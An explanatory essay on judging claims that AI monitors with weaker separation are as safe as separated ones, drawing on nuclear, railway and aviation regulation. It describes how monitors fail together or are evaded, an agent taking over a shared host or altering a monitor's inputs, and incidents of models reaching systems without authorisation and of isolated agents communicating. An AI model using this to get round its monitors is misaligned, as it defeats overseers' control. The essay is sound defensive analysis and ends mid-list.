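# Equivalence Arguments for Relaxing Separation Between Redundant AI Monitors

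## Redundant monitors, separation and the claim of equivalent safety

A monitor is a model, a program or a person that checks what an AI system does and can block an action or raise an alarm. An AI agent is a system that runs commands, edits files or makes payments with little human help. Developers increasingly set several monitors to watch one agent, so that one monitor can catch what another misses. Engineers call this redundancy, meaning that more than one component can perform the same safety function. Redundancy protects little if a single fault can disable every component at once, so designers separate the components by running them on different computers, feeding them different data or assigning them to different teams.

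Separation takes time and money, so a developer may want to relax it and argue that the simpler design is just as safe. In this equivalence claim, the developer argues that a relaxed design, which has weaker separation, is at least as safe as a separated baseline design, within a stated margin. The margin is the largest loss of safety that still counts as equivalent. The assessor, the person or body that accepts or rejects the claim, must decide whether the evidence supports it. Regulators of ships, nuclear plants and aircraft have judged similar claims.

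### Why developers use several monitors

In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, a preprint about agents that pay invoices, Zanolini (2026) counts language models, rule engines and humans as monitors. The automated ones are also called guardrails, safety classifiers and judges. Some monitors check an action before it runs and can stop it. Others read the logs afterwards and can only raise an alarm, which is useful where someone can still undo the damage.

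Any single monitor will miss things. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, by default asks its user to approve commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these requests, and many stop paying close attention over time. The programmer Willison likewise doubts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps makes anyone safe. Auto mode replaces the human approver with a language model classifier. Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user authorised, and it let through about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out of the system.

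Developers add layers because of figures like these. In its alignment risk update of April 2026, Anthropic describes two monitors that read logs of internal use, one with access to only the model's output and the other with access to the prompt as well. Researchers then review about 50 flagged sessions a week. Humans and a separate automated reviewer check code before it enters shared codebases, and the most autonomous agents run either in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) or under a classifier that can block them. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, similarly lists safety training, behavioural testing, automated code review and monitoring of a model's written reasoning as complementary layers. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* also reports classifiers that read a model's internal activations and run alongside automated investigators.

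Developers sometimes lack the layers of defence they need. In three incidents during tests, Claude models reached real computer systems without authorisation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) later acknowledged that the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several.

Two checks in a row are not always redundant, though. Auto mode's classifier first applies a fast filter that leans towards blocking, then reasons more slowly about whatever the filter flagged. An action runs if either stage clears it. Compared with the filter alone, the full pipeline wrongly blocked far fewer harmless actions in real traffic (0.4% instead of 8.5%), but it missed 17% of the 52 overreaching actions, up from 6.6%. In a redundant pair, either monitor can block an action, so adding the second monitor reduces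 misses but increases wrongful blocks. Two independent monitors that each wrongly block 0.4% of harmless actions will together block about 0.8% of them.

### Joint misses, independence and diversity

Take 10,000 harmful actions and two monitors, each of which misses 1% of them, or 100 actions. What matters for safety is the number of joint misses, the harmful actions that both monitors let through. Suppose first that the monitors are independent, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. The second monitor then misses 1% of the 100 actions that got past the first, and a single action gets through, a joint miss rate of 0.01%. Now suppose that the monitors always fail together. The second monitor misses all 100, the joint miss rate is 1%, and the developer has paid for two monitors and got the protection of one. In general:

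P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

The last factor accounts for the whole difference between a joint miss rate of 0.01% and one of 1%, and it can't be calculated from the monitors' individual miss rates. If the second monitor missed 10 of the 100, the joint rate would be 0.1%, ten times the rate under independence. The joint rate can also fall below 0.01% if the second monitor is especially good at catching what the first misses.

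A developer with good monitors has proportionally more to lose from anything that makes them fail together. Two monitors that each miss 17% would jointly miss about 2.9% if they failed independently and 17% if they always failed together, a factor of about six. The factor is a hundred at a miss rate of 1% and a thousand at 0.1%.

Separation is a means to independence, and how well it works depends on what the components still have in common. It is easy to mistake for independence because it is the part that an inspector can see. Two monitors on separate servers are still far from independent if they use the same base model (the trained language model underneath a monitor) and the same instructions, because they will tend to miss the same disguised deletion.

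Designers can also use diversity, building the redundant components differently so that they are less likely to share a flaw. Zanolini added a rule engine, which compares the fields of a payment, to a pool of language models that read text. Persuasive wording that misleads a language model has no effect on a comparison of account numbers. But a rule engine and a language model can approve the same false payment if they rely on the same false record, so diverse components are not necessarily independent either.

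### What each kind of separation protects against

A shared cause is anything whose fault can make two or more redundant components fail together, and engineers call the result a common-cause failure. A shared cause can be as small as a single flag. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one flag switched off both the classifiers that block help with biological weapons and the logging of what they flagged on the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on Claude's answers. The logs might have exposed the gap, which took eleven months to come to light. Anthropic's later review of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse.

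Each kind of separation removes some shared causes and leaves others in place.

**Physical or host separation** puts monitors on different machines, and sometimes in different networks or buildings. It protects against a crash, a power cut, a bad software update or an intruder on one machine. Anthropic's April update includes network segmentation, which isolates environments of different sensitivity so that a breach in one does not spread easily to another. Physical separation does not protect against an error of judgement that both monitors make while their machines are working normally.

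**Data and input separation** gives monitors different evidence. Zanolini imagines three strong language models that all check a supplier's invoice by reading the same e-mail. If the e-mail is forged, all three are wrong, and they amount to "one monitor counted three times". If one instead reads the invoice, another the company's own vendor record and another the supplier's portal, the forgery reaches only one of them. Accountants have long done this by matching the purchase order, goods receipt and invoice. Only one of the published AI monitor designs that Zanolini reviewed gave its monitors different sources of evidence.

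Auto mode separates inputs in another way. Its classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands and requests the agent issues), but not the agent's prose or the results of its tools. A misleading web page can therefore influence the agent without reaching the classifier directly. A second monitor, a probe, scans the tool results before the agent receives them.

**Base-model separation** guards against shared blind spots. Two monitors built on one model share its training, so they are likely to misread the same things. How often different models err together has to be measured. In April 2026, both of Anthropic's log monitors and its automated code reviewer ran on Claude Opus 4.6. A table in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) shows that by August the monitor that reads prompts as well as outputs had moved to Opus 4.8, while the other stayed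 on 4.6. Using two versions of one developer's model provides weaker separation than using models from two developers, but it is probably better than using the same model for both monitors.

A monitor that shares its base model with the agent might also be too lenient towards a copy of itself. Anthropic ran a few small tests of this and saw no concerning behaviour, but cautioned that the scenarios were probably not very realistic and that another Claude model had done most of the grading.

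**Credential separation** means no single account or key can change or disable both monitors. It protects against a stolen password, a careless administrator and an agent that comes across a key it should not have. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve access to model weights, the files that make up a trained model. It also asks outside testers to keep access keys outside the environment where the tested model runs. The same reasoning applies to monitor settings.

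**Communication separation** hides each monitor's verdict from the other until both have decided. Without it, one monitor's error can lead the other to make the same error, because a monitor that receives the verdict "safe" along with an action may scrutinize the action less. Some designers also restrict what monitors see to hide signals that the monitors could use to collude.

**Team separation** addresses human mistakes that could affect both monitors. A team that writes the instructions for both will put any misunderstanding of the policy into both, and a team that handles the alarms from both can dismiss them for the same bad reason. Human reviewers at Anthropic, for example, sometimes dismissed automated monitors' flags on faulty training environments as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

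### Reasons for relaxing separation

A developer may have good reasons for proposing to weaken some of these barriers, the most obvious being cost. Each additional model-based monitor has to process the agent's activity again, and eWeek describes the overhead of OpenAI's new controls as substantial. Sharing computation between monitors saves money. The two stages of auto mode's classifier, for example, receive the same prompt except for the final instruction, so the second stage can reuse nearly all of the computation that the first has stored. Monitors with different base models cannot share stored computation, and monitors with different inputs can share little of it.

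Delay matters most for monitors that check an action before it runs, because the agent has to wait for them. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside the user's project without calling the classifier, partly to avoid slowing routine work. Two monitors on separate hosts can work at the same time, but the agent still waits for the slower one and for the network between them. False alarms can also delay much legitimate work if a monitor raises many of them. At OpenAI, a flagged process stops if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

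Separation also creates interfaces, which can fail. When one Claude Code agent delegates work to another, the classifier monitoring the second agent receives the first agent's instruction where the user's request would normally be, so every task looks authorised. Anthropic had to add one check when work is delegated and another when the results are returned. The company also found that some training runs had accidentally trained on the model's private reasoning. It traced the fault to several misconfigurations and responded by holding all environments to an agreed specification. A design with fewer boundaries has fewer places for such errors, which is a gain in safety as well as convenience.

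The most interesting argument for relaxing separation is that monitors may detect more when they share context. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company added monitoring of whole trajectories, the full sequence of an agent's steps, after a model built for long tasks failed in ways that earlier evaluations had missed. Monitors can also pass context to one another, as when the Anthropic log monitor that reads prompts and outputs receives everything that the output-only monitor has flagged.

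But more context does not always help. Auto mode's classifier does not receive the agent's messages or the tool results, so it cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job's name or made it up. But when Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on overreaching actions. Anthropic suspects that a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent's own framing less chance to influence the verdict. Also hiding the user's messages produced the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. A developer who expects shared context to help has to test it on the monitors in question.

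### An illustrative case

In an invented case, a company runs a coding agent that can change files, delete data and deploy software. Two monitors, A and B, check each action before it runs, and either can block it. Both read the proposed action. A also reads the user's requests, and B also reads an inventory of the company's systems to determine what the action would affect. Each misses 1% of harmful actions. They have different base models and hosts, different teams maintain them, and neither receives the other's verdict.

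The developer proposes three changes:

| | Baseline design | Relaxed design |
|---|---|---|
| Host | One for A, another for B | **One shared host** (change 1) |
| Base model | Different for A and B | **One shared base model** (change 2) |
| Communication | B decides without A's verdict | **B sees A's verdict before deciding** (change 3) |
| Other inputs | Different for A and B | Unchanged |
| Teams | Different for A and B | Unchanged |

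Sharing a host would save money and avoid a trip across the network. Sharing a base model would leave one model to test and update instead of two. The developer expects that if B sees A's verdict, it will look harder at whatever A found doubtful and so catch more. To make up for the lost separation, the developer also offers a compensating measure, a rule engine that blocks a fixed list of destructive commands. The developer claims that with this rule engine in place, the relaxed design is at least as safe as the baseline.

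This claim should not be judged against a joint miss rate of 0.01%, because A and B both have to read the proposed action itself, and an action that looks harmless may get past both even in the baseline design. The baseline's true joint miss rate is between 0.01% and 1%, probably not close to either figure. The developer has to establish that rate before anyone can say whether the relaxed design matches it.

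## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Two people can see the same test results for a relaxed design and disagree about whether it is "at least as safe". One may compare it with the company's written policy and the other with the system as it ran last month. One may count total failures, while the other objects to even one new kind of failure. A developer should therefore settle what the claim means before testing it, because once the results are in, it is tempting to choose whichever comparison the design passes.

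### What the separation was for

American nuclear operators face a similar task when they ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to approve a change to a plant. The NRC advises them, in *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), to identify everything the change affects and to consider the original reasons for each requirement. For monitors, this means listing the failures each barrier is meant to stop. The reasons may be in design documents or incident reports, or only in the memory of whoever wrote the policy. If nobody recorded them, the developer can imagine the barrier removed and ask what single fault could then get a harmful action past both monitors.

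In the case of the coding agent watched by monitors A and B, the three proposed changes affect at least four kinds of failure:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Barrier in the baseline design |
|---|---|---|
| Host fault | A crash or a faulty update disables both monitors | Separate hosts |
| Host takeover | An intruder, or the agent itself, gains control of one machine and alters both monitors | Separate hosts |
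| Shared misreading | Both monitors take the same disguised action for a harmless one | Different base models |
| Copied error | A wrongly allows an action and B follows | B decides without A's verdict |

The list should cover both what a barrier's designers intended and what the barrier does in practice. A and B may run on different hosts only because two teams bought the machines in different years, but using separate hosts still stops one crash from disabling both.

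A list of possible failures will omit any that nobody has foreseen. The NRC values defence in depth, the use of successive layers of protection, partly because it guards against such failures, which risk calculations also leave out. Separate hosts offer some of this protection because they confine many faults to one machine, whatever the cause. A rule engine that blocks a fixed list of commands offers very little, so in this respect it is a poor substitute for separate hosts, even if it performs well in tests.

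Going back to the reasons can also help the developer. The NRC expects operators to find requirements that are stricter than safety requires, as well as places where the plant needs more protection. If the developer separated the hosts only because one machine was too slow to run two monitors, that reason no longer applies once a new machine is fast enough. But separate hosts also protect against a host takeover, and the developer still has to account for that protection.

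### Choosing the baseline

The developer could compare the relaxed design with the rule as written, with a compliant design as it performs in practice, or with the system now running. These comparisons can give opposite answers. Suppose the company's policy requires two independent monitors, each missing no more than 1% of harmful actions. In tests, a compliant design jointly misses 20 harmful actions in 10,000. The system now running misses 50, because nobody has updated B's inventory for months. The relaxed design misses 30, so it is worse than the compliant design but better than the running system.

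| Baseline | Joint misses in 10,000 | The relaxed design, with 30, has |
|---|---|---|
| Rule as written, read as full independence | 1 | 30 times as many |
| Compliant design as it performs | 20 | half as many again |
| System now running | 50 | 40% fewer |

Taken literally, the written rule sets a standard that even the separated design fails, so it is more useful for deciding which design counts as compliant. Using the running system as the standard has advantages, because the developer already has data on it and the company would otherwise keep using it. But this standard rewards neglect, because the worse the company maintains its monitors, the easier they are to match. It can also be unfair, because a company that voluntarily added a third monitor would face a higher standard than one that did the minimum, and might regret adding it.

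The best baseline is usually the compliant design as it actually performs. To measure it, the developer may have to repair the running system or build a test copy. The NRC takes a similar approach. It judges a change against the plant's licensing basis, the set of rules and commitments under which the plant operates, but wants the risk calculation to reflect the plant as built and operated, including voluntary measures. If the plant has fallen short of those rules, the operator should fix the shortfall.

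A rule can also use two baselines at once, the existing condition for an old installation and the current standard for a new or largely rebuilt one. Under Germany's railway construction and operating ordinance, the *Eisenbahn-Bau- und Betriebsordnung (EBO)* (1967), most tracks in a new station must be at least 4.50 metres apart. An old station with tracks 4.20 metres apart may keep them but may not move them closer together without an exception. If the station is comprehensively rebuilt, the 4.50 metre minimum applies.

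The European Union's voluntary code of practice, which offers developers of the most advanced AI models a way to comply with the AI Act, allows a comparison of this kind between models, though not between arrangements of monitors. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, a developer can avoid some duties, such as independent external evaluation, by showing that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The developer must know enough about the reference model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The reference model must also have either passed a full risk assessment or been on the market before the chapter was published. The second route is much weaker, because being on the market is little evidence of safety. If a reference model later loses its status, the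 developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

Baselines also need a date. In its comments on a proposed reform, Deutsche Bahn, Germany's state-owned railway company, welcomed a cut-off that would fix the applicable rulebook at the time of application. For monitors, the developer should record the model versions, instructions and data sources in use on a given day. Otherwise a supplier's update could change the baseline during the test. And if the relaxed design runs on a newer model than the baseline, the developer may credit the design with an improvement that comes from the model.

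### Comparing each kind of failure or the total

Suppose the developer extends the rule engine until the relaxed design misses only 12 in 10,000 harmful actions on ordinary days, and suppose the agent attempts 10,000 harmful actions a year. About once every four years, a faulty update on the shared host makes both monitors approve everything for 18 hours, and about 20 harmful actions get through. These outages add an average of about five missed actions a year to the 12 missed on ordinary days.

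| Harmful actions let through per year | Baseline design | Relaxed design |
|---|---|---|
| Both monitors misjudge the action | 20 | 12 |
| A host fault disables both monitors | almost 0 | 5 |
| Total | 20 | 17 |

The relaxed design misses fewer harmful actions in total, on average. But a one-year trial would probably show 12 misses against 20 and no sign of the new failure, which happens in only one year out of four. When it does happen, 20 harmful actions get through in less than a day. The average of five misses a year from this failure also assumes that harmful actions arrive at their usual rate while it lasts, but an intruder who disabled the host on purpose would save the worst ones for those hours.

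The NRC has rules against hiding such losses when an operator combines several changes in one request. The combined changes should not create any significant new sequence of failures, and the shared host creates one here. An operator also may not use improvements against unlikely events, such as earthquakes, to offset added risk from likelier ones, such as a ruptured steam generator tube. Even when the risk calculation includes common-cause failures, the NRC wants the operator to consider separately whether the change adds or strengthens a shared cause of failure or weakens a defence against one. The EU chapter also requires a separate comparison for each risk, and a new model does not qualify if its developer can foresee a materially different way for the harm to occur.

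There is still a good argument for comparing totals. A harmful action does the same damage whichever kind of failure let it through. Almost every redesign makes something slightly worse, so a strict class-by-class test could block a change that prevents eight harms because it causes one. An assessor who divides failures finely enough can always find a class that got worse. The NRC itself relies partly on a total, the expected frequency of damage to the reactor core from all causes, and accepts that adding one defence can make up for weakening another.

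The best solution is to keep the total within the margin and also give each class of failure its own ceiling, with a low one for any new common-cause failure. Severe harms need separate limits too, since a plain count gives a deleted test file the same weight as a deleted customer database. It also matters whether the claim is about a rate or a number. If the relaxed design is faster and the agent does twice as much work, the share of harmful actions that the monitors miss may stay the same while the number missed each year doubles.

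### Setting the margin and the burden of proof

A margin is easier to judge as a number of events than as a percentage. In the example, an extra 0.05 percentage points means five more harmful actions a year. An assessor might accept five deleted test files but not even one deleted database. The margin should depend on the harm, not on how much testing the developer can do, although a small margin requires a large test.

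The EU chapter requires developers to allow for uncertainty, such as measurement errors or missing information about the reference model, with a "sufficiently wide safety margin". Unlike an equivalence margin, which makes the claim easier to prove, this safety margin makes it harder.

Small losses also add up. Suppose the developer relaxes the design four times, always using the last approved design as the baseline, and each change makes the monitors jointly miss five more harmful actions a year. Joint misses double from 20 to 40 a year, even though every claim was within its margin. The NRC expects its decisions to account for the cumulative effect of changes. For monitors, the simplest protection is to compare every later proposal with the original separated design.

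When the evidence is weak, whether a change goes ahead depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a test of 1,000 harmful actions finds two joint misses in the baseline design and three in the relaxed one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The change goes ahead if the assessor has to prove that the relaxed design is worse, but not if the developer has to prove that it is no worse.

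The NRC requires an operator who asks for a change to justify the methods and data behind the request. Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense for monitors too, because the developer has the data and gains from the change. Some rules are stricter than they need to be, and the separated design may never have had to pass such a test, so this burden could protect it merely because it came first. But the developer has to measure the baseline anyway, and those measurements will show if the separation achieves little.

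### Four kinds of permission

A developer who cannot prove equivalence may still have a good case for another kind of permission. People often confuse the following four kinds, and evidence for one may only weakly support another.

| Permission | What the developer has to show | Can safety fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding of equivalence | The relaxed design is at least as safe as the baseline | Only within the margin |
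| Exemption because the rule's purpose is met | Something else already achieves that purpose in this system | Not for that purpose, but perhaps elsewhere |
| Finding that compliance is impractical | Compliance is impossible or far too costly | Yes |
| Acceptance of a small increase in risk | The increase is small and the benefits justify it | Yes, by a stated amount |

Section 2 of the German railway ordinance, the *Eisenbahn-Bau- und Betriebsordnung (EBO)*, contains a pure equivalence clause. Railway installations and vehicles must meet the requirements of safety and order. They count as doing so if they follow the ordinance and, where it has no express provision, the recognised rules of technology, meaning established engineering practice. A railway may depart from those recognised rules if there is proof that doing so is at least as safe as following them. The clause makes no exception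 for cost or difficulty. It leaves open whether the railway should compare each kind of failure or the total. Regulators of ships and aircraft use similar phrases, "equivalent integrity" and "equivalent level of safety".

The German clause does not apply to the ordinance's own provisions. For example, the ordinance forbids level crossings on main lines where trains may travel faster than 160 km/h. A railway cannot build a crossing there by proving under section 2 that a new barrier would make it equally safe. It would need an exception under section 3, which names the ministries and authorities that can grant one. An AI developer could divide its policy in the same way, allowing equivalence claims for some kinds of separation and requiring approval from someone more senior to relax others, perhaps the separation of credentials.

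A developer who seeks an exemption because the rule's purpose is already met has to show only that, not that the whole design is equally safe. Suppose the developer's rule requires separate credentials so that nobody can switch off both monitors with one stolen key. If monitor A runs from read-only storage and no key can alter it, that purpose is already met. But separate credentials may also keep an intruder from reading both monitors' logs, and an assessor who looks only at the stated purpose would miss the loss of that protection. US nuclear law also provides for exemptions.

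A developer can show that compliance is impractical without showing that the alternative is as safe. For example, a company that may run only one approved base model on an isolated network cannot give A and B different models. That may be a good reason to let it operate, probably with limits on what the agent can do, but it is not evidence that two monitors on one model are as safe as two monitors on different models. If a developer argues that separation is both unnecessary and too expensive, the assessor should ask for evidence of each claim.

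Someone who accepts a small increase in risk admits that safety will fall. The NRC's 2018 guidance sets limits on increases in the risk of core damage. The NRC will consider an increase of less than one in a million per reactor per year even if the operator has not calculated the total risk. For an increase between one in a million and one in 100,000, the operator must show that the plant's total is below one in 10,000. The NRC would not normally consider a larger increase. The limits for a large early release of radioactive material are ten times stricter. All these limits are approximate, and risk is only one part of the decision, since the plant must also keep enough defence in depth and safety margin.

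The NRC acknowledges that it could in theory have set a looser policy, such as letting operators drop any measure that adequate protection does not require. It chose a stricter one because risk calculations are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging even in a mature industry. This reasoning applies more strongly to AI monitors, which have a much shorter record. But the NRC's figures may soon change. According to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, the May 2025 order gave the agency 18 months, until late November 2026, to finish revising its regulations and guidance.

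An equivalence claim and a proposal to accept a small increase in risk both permit some loss, but the assessor treats benefits differently in each. The NRC wants an operator who proposes an increase to describe benefits in proportion to it. In an equivalence claim, the assessor disregards savings and convenience, and the margin has to be small enough that it needs no benefit to justify it. A developer who asks for a wide margin because the relaxed design is cheaper is asking the assessor to accept more risk.

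One application can combine several permissions. For example, separate NRC guidance covers exemption requests that draw on the 2018 approach to risk. Combining permissions is fine as long as the developer makes clear which evidence supports which request.

### Bad and good claims for the three changes

For the coding agent, the developer takes as its baseline the compliant separated design as it stood on 1 October 2026, which jointly misses 20 harmful actions in 10,000. The assessor agrees to a total margin of five more, and the developer allots one to the shared host, two to the shared base model and two to the visible verdict. The claims might then read as follows:

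| Change | Bad claim | Good claim |
|---|---|---|
| Shared host | The new host is available 99.9% of the time, so sharing it is safe. | If the host crashes or a faulty update disables a monitor, the agent stops until both monitors work again. Host faults and takeovers let through at most one more harmful action a year than in the baseline. |
| Shared base model | Each monitor still misses only 1% of harmful actions, so the pair is as safe as before. | On harmful actions that the developer did not use to build the monitors, and with the rule engine off, the pair jointly misses at most 22 in 10,000. |
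| B sees A's verdict | B catches more when it knows what A thought. | Of every 100 harmful actions that A wrongly allows, B misses at most 22 when it sees the verdict, against 20 when it does not. The limit of 22 also applies to actions with text written to mislead A. |

Availability of 99.9% leaves almost nine hours a year without a working host, and the bad claim does not establish whether the agent can act during that time. The developer can test the first half of the good claim by cutting the power and installing faulty updates. The takeover is harder to test, because anyone with full control of the shared host controls both monitors, and no test will show how often someone will gain that control. Without convincing evidence that takeovers are rare enough, the developer should keep separate hosts or ask the assessor to accept a small increase in risk.

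The bad claim about the base model gives each monitor's miss rate but omits the joint miss rate. The developer should first test the monitors with the rule engine off. The rule engine catches only the commands on its list, so it could improve the overall result even if the two monitors became more alike in what else they miss. A second test with the rule engine on would then show how much it compensates for the misses they share.

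When B can see A's verdict, the harmful actions that matter are the ones A allows, because A has already stopped the rest, and the verdict B sees on them is always wrong. The developer hopes that B will examine doubtful actions more closely, but this can happen only if A sometimes allows an action and flags it to B as doubtful.

The developer also has to test the three changes together. The NRC expects operators to evaluate combined changes individually and as a whole, and these changes could easily reinforce one another. For example, B may be more likely to accept A's mistaken verdict if both run on the same base model. The complete relaxed design, with the rule engine on, should therefore let through at most 25 harmful actions in 10,000, with no more than one of the additional misses coming from the shared host. The version with the extended rule engine lets through 17 a year on average,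 which is within the total limit, but it would still fail because the shared host adds five misses.

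## Finding what the relaxed design lets fail together

The developer of the coding agent has proposed three changes, but a design change usually makes components share more than the proposal lists. For example, if monitors A and B move to one host, they also share administrators, a disk and perhaps an update schedule. Engineers look for such links with a dependent failure analysis, a systematic search for faults that could affect several components at once. This analysis should come before testing, because a test covers only the faults that someone thought to include.

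### Listing what stands behind each monitor

The developer can start by following one proposed action through each monitor until the agent either runs it or stops. For each monitor, the developer lists the resources it needs (host, network, base model, credentials), the inputs it reads, and the decisions people have made for it, such as the written policy, the instructions and the list of actions that skip the check.

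Each item depends on others. Monitor B, for example, reads an inventory of the company's systems. If the company's deployment tool updates that inventory automatically, the agent can change what B reads, because the agent deploys software.

The developer then marks which items A and B share in the baseline design and which they share in the relaxed design. Items shared in both designs belong on the list too, because a change elsewhere can make them more dangerous. For example, A and B read the same proposed action in both designs, but a disguised command in that action may have to mislead only one model, instead of two different ones, if the monitors share a base model.

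Deciding how finely to divide a monitor takes judgement. Experts from the aviation authorities of Brazil, the European Union, the United States and Canada discuss the same problem in the Certification Management Team's *Interpretation harmonization addressing Common Modes Errors in Critical Systems in Large Aircraft*. If engineers treat a flight control computer as one box, they may miss that a single error could affect both a control function and the function that monitors it. If they analyse every small filter separately, each one looks simple and error-free, and they overlook errors in how the filters work together. For an AI monitor, a useful division might be input preparation, the base model, the instructions, the threshold and the delivery of the verdict.

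The Certification Management Team also wants engineers to record every weakness at this stage, even those an existing protection covers, and to consider the protections afterwards. Otherwise the developer might omit the shared base model because the rule engine seems to cover it.

### Three questions about each shared item

For each item the monitors share, the developer asks what fault it could carry, whether anyone would notice it, and whether the fault could spread from one monitor to the other.

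A fault can make the monitors give wrong verdicts or no verdicts at all, and the developer has to consider both. For example, if the shared host crashes, neither monitor can answer. If the agent stops whenever a monitor fails to answer, the crash delays the work but lets no unchecked action through. If the agent carries on after ten seconds without an answer, it acts with neither monitor checking it.

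Faults that nobody notices, which aircraft engineers call latent failures, do more damage because they last longer. *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aircraft, recommends that manufacturers first eliminate significant latent failures as far as is practical, for instance with automatic fault detection. For those that remain, one acceptable approach is to keep the failure rate, multiplied by the time the failure can stay hidden, at or below 1/1000. By that standard, a monitor that silently stops working about once a year would need a check at least every 8.8 hours. The developer could test it with a harmless action that it should block. Each monitor needs its own test, because if either can block the action, a block shows only that at least one of them works.

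A fault spreads when one monitor's failure causes the other's. On a shared host, monitor A might use up the memory that monitor B needs. If B waits for A's verdict, B can't answer while A is stuck. Rules for ships with joined power systems deal with the same danger.

The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and a single failure must not lead to a catastrophe. Likewise, when a developer cannot tell whether two monitor failures are linked, the empty cell in the developer's table should count as "shared" until someone has evidence to the contrary.

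### Neighbours, outside events and common errors

Aircraft engineers divide the search into three studies, together called common-cause analysis. Kazula's *Common cause analysis of the air supply system*, for example, covers the air supply of a fuel-cell aircraft engine. Each of the three studies has a counterpart for AI monitors.

Zonal safety analysis examines equipment installed close together in an aircraft. For each zone, engineers ask whether a fault that is tolerable on its own could damage neighbouring equipment. They also consider mechanics' mistakes and installers' choices, such as where to route a cable. For monitors, a zone is anything that puts components within reach of one another, such as a host, a cloud account or a network segment. The developer should list every program on the shared host, including those unrelated to monitoring, because a logging tool that fills the disk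 is normally a nuisance but could stop both monitors. Someone should also compare the running system with the diagram, since administrators sometimes open temporary connections and forget to close them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported for the research organisation METR that supposedly isolated agents had communicated, so the developer has to keep checking isolation in operation.

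Particular-risk analysis starts from events outside the systems, such as a fire, a bird strike or a burst tyre, and traces everything that each event could damage, at once or in sequence. For monitors, these events include a cloud outage, a supplier withdrawing a model at short notice, a stolen administrator password and the publication of a text that gets past many models' safeguards. Bird strikes happen by chance, but an attacker who knows the design will look for an event that disables both monitors. A long record without such an event is therefore weaker evidence for monitors than for aircraft.

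Common-mode analysis tests whether failures that a safety calculation treats as independent are independent. Engineers look for errors in specification, design, manufacture, installation and maintenance, which can affect components even at opposite ends of the aircraft. The Certification Management Team gives the example of two control channels whose software is built with different compilers. This protects against a faulty compiler, but not against an error in the source code or requirements. Rewording a requirement does not make it independent either, so two sets of monitor instructions that paraphrase one policy will repeat any errors in the policy. A developer who relies on diversity should therefore state what differs, what remains the same and which errors the difference would protect against.

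### Shared causes particular to AI monitors

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) considers what happens when related AI models write software, defend it and test it. It lists six things they can share: training data, model ancestry, training methods and vendor, tools and instructions, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Choosing a different vendor deals with only one of these and part of another. The same reasoning helps identify at least seven causes of failure that monitors can share.

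A shared base model is especially worrying if the agent runs on it too, because the agent and both monitors may then have the same blind spots. Buying the monitors from two suppliers helps, but one supplier may have trained its model on the other's outputs, and models from different suppliers also make many of the same mistakes.

Even unrelated base models may have learned from the same public text, so someone who plants misleading material there can reach both. Companies can also create an overlap by training both monitors on the same past incidents, which leaves both weak on anything those incidents did not include. Ghanem suggests asking suppliers to disclose overlaps and planting harmless marker texts in public sources to see which models pick them up.

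An error in the written policy is harder to find because both monitors can apply the policy perfectly. Suppose the policy allows the agent to delete temporary files, and a team has stored customer records in a folder called "temp". Both monitors would let the agent delete the folder. Tests that grade the monitors against the policy will not reveal the problem, so the person responsible for the policy has to review what it permits.

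Zanolini found that monitors reading the same evidence source tended to be misled together. Aircraft have the same weakness, and the FAA lists sensors that supply several systems as one example of a common cause.

An update pipeline, the chain of tools that delivers new software, instructions and model versions, can send one bad release to both monitors on the same day, even if they run in different buildings. Updating B a few days after A gives the developer a chance to find the fault before it reaches B, provided someone tests A in the meantime.

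Many monitors give each action a suspicion score and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. If one file sets the threshold for two monitors, a typing error can disable both, and a manager tired of false alarms can quickly weaken both. The only symptom is fewer alarms, which looks like good news. Separate files solve only part of the problem, because two teams that tune their thresholds on the same test actions may still allow the same borderline cases.

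Finally, B may copy a wrong "allow" from A, and text in the explanation attached to the verdict may mislead B. Ghanem predicts that a human reviewer who sees a machine's verdict first will be more likely to miss what the machine missed, though the evidence so far is indirect. A reviewer can avoid this by recording a judgement before seeing the verdict.

The same remedy could work for B. B would decide without A's verdict, then see the verdict and could change "allow" to "block" but not the reverse. B could still look harder at whatever A found doubtful. This would require extra computation and probably cause more false alarms.

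### Shared weaknesses in how developers make models safe

The base models of A and B may come from different developers who used the same methods to make them safe. Dung and Mai (2025) ask in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* whether such methods would fail under the same conditions, in which case combining them would add little protection.

They compare seven alignment techniques, methods for making AI systems behave as intended, with seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are cheap to add to current models. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another on ratings by an AI, and another uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. In Dung and Mai's assessment, five of the seven conditions threaten all three:

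- AI capabilities become very high or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
- Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behaviour in general.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
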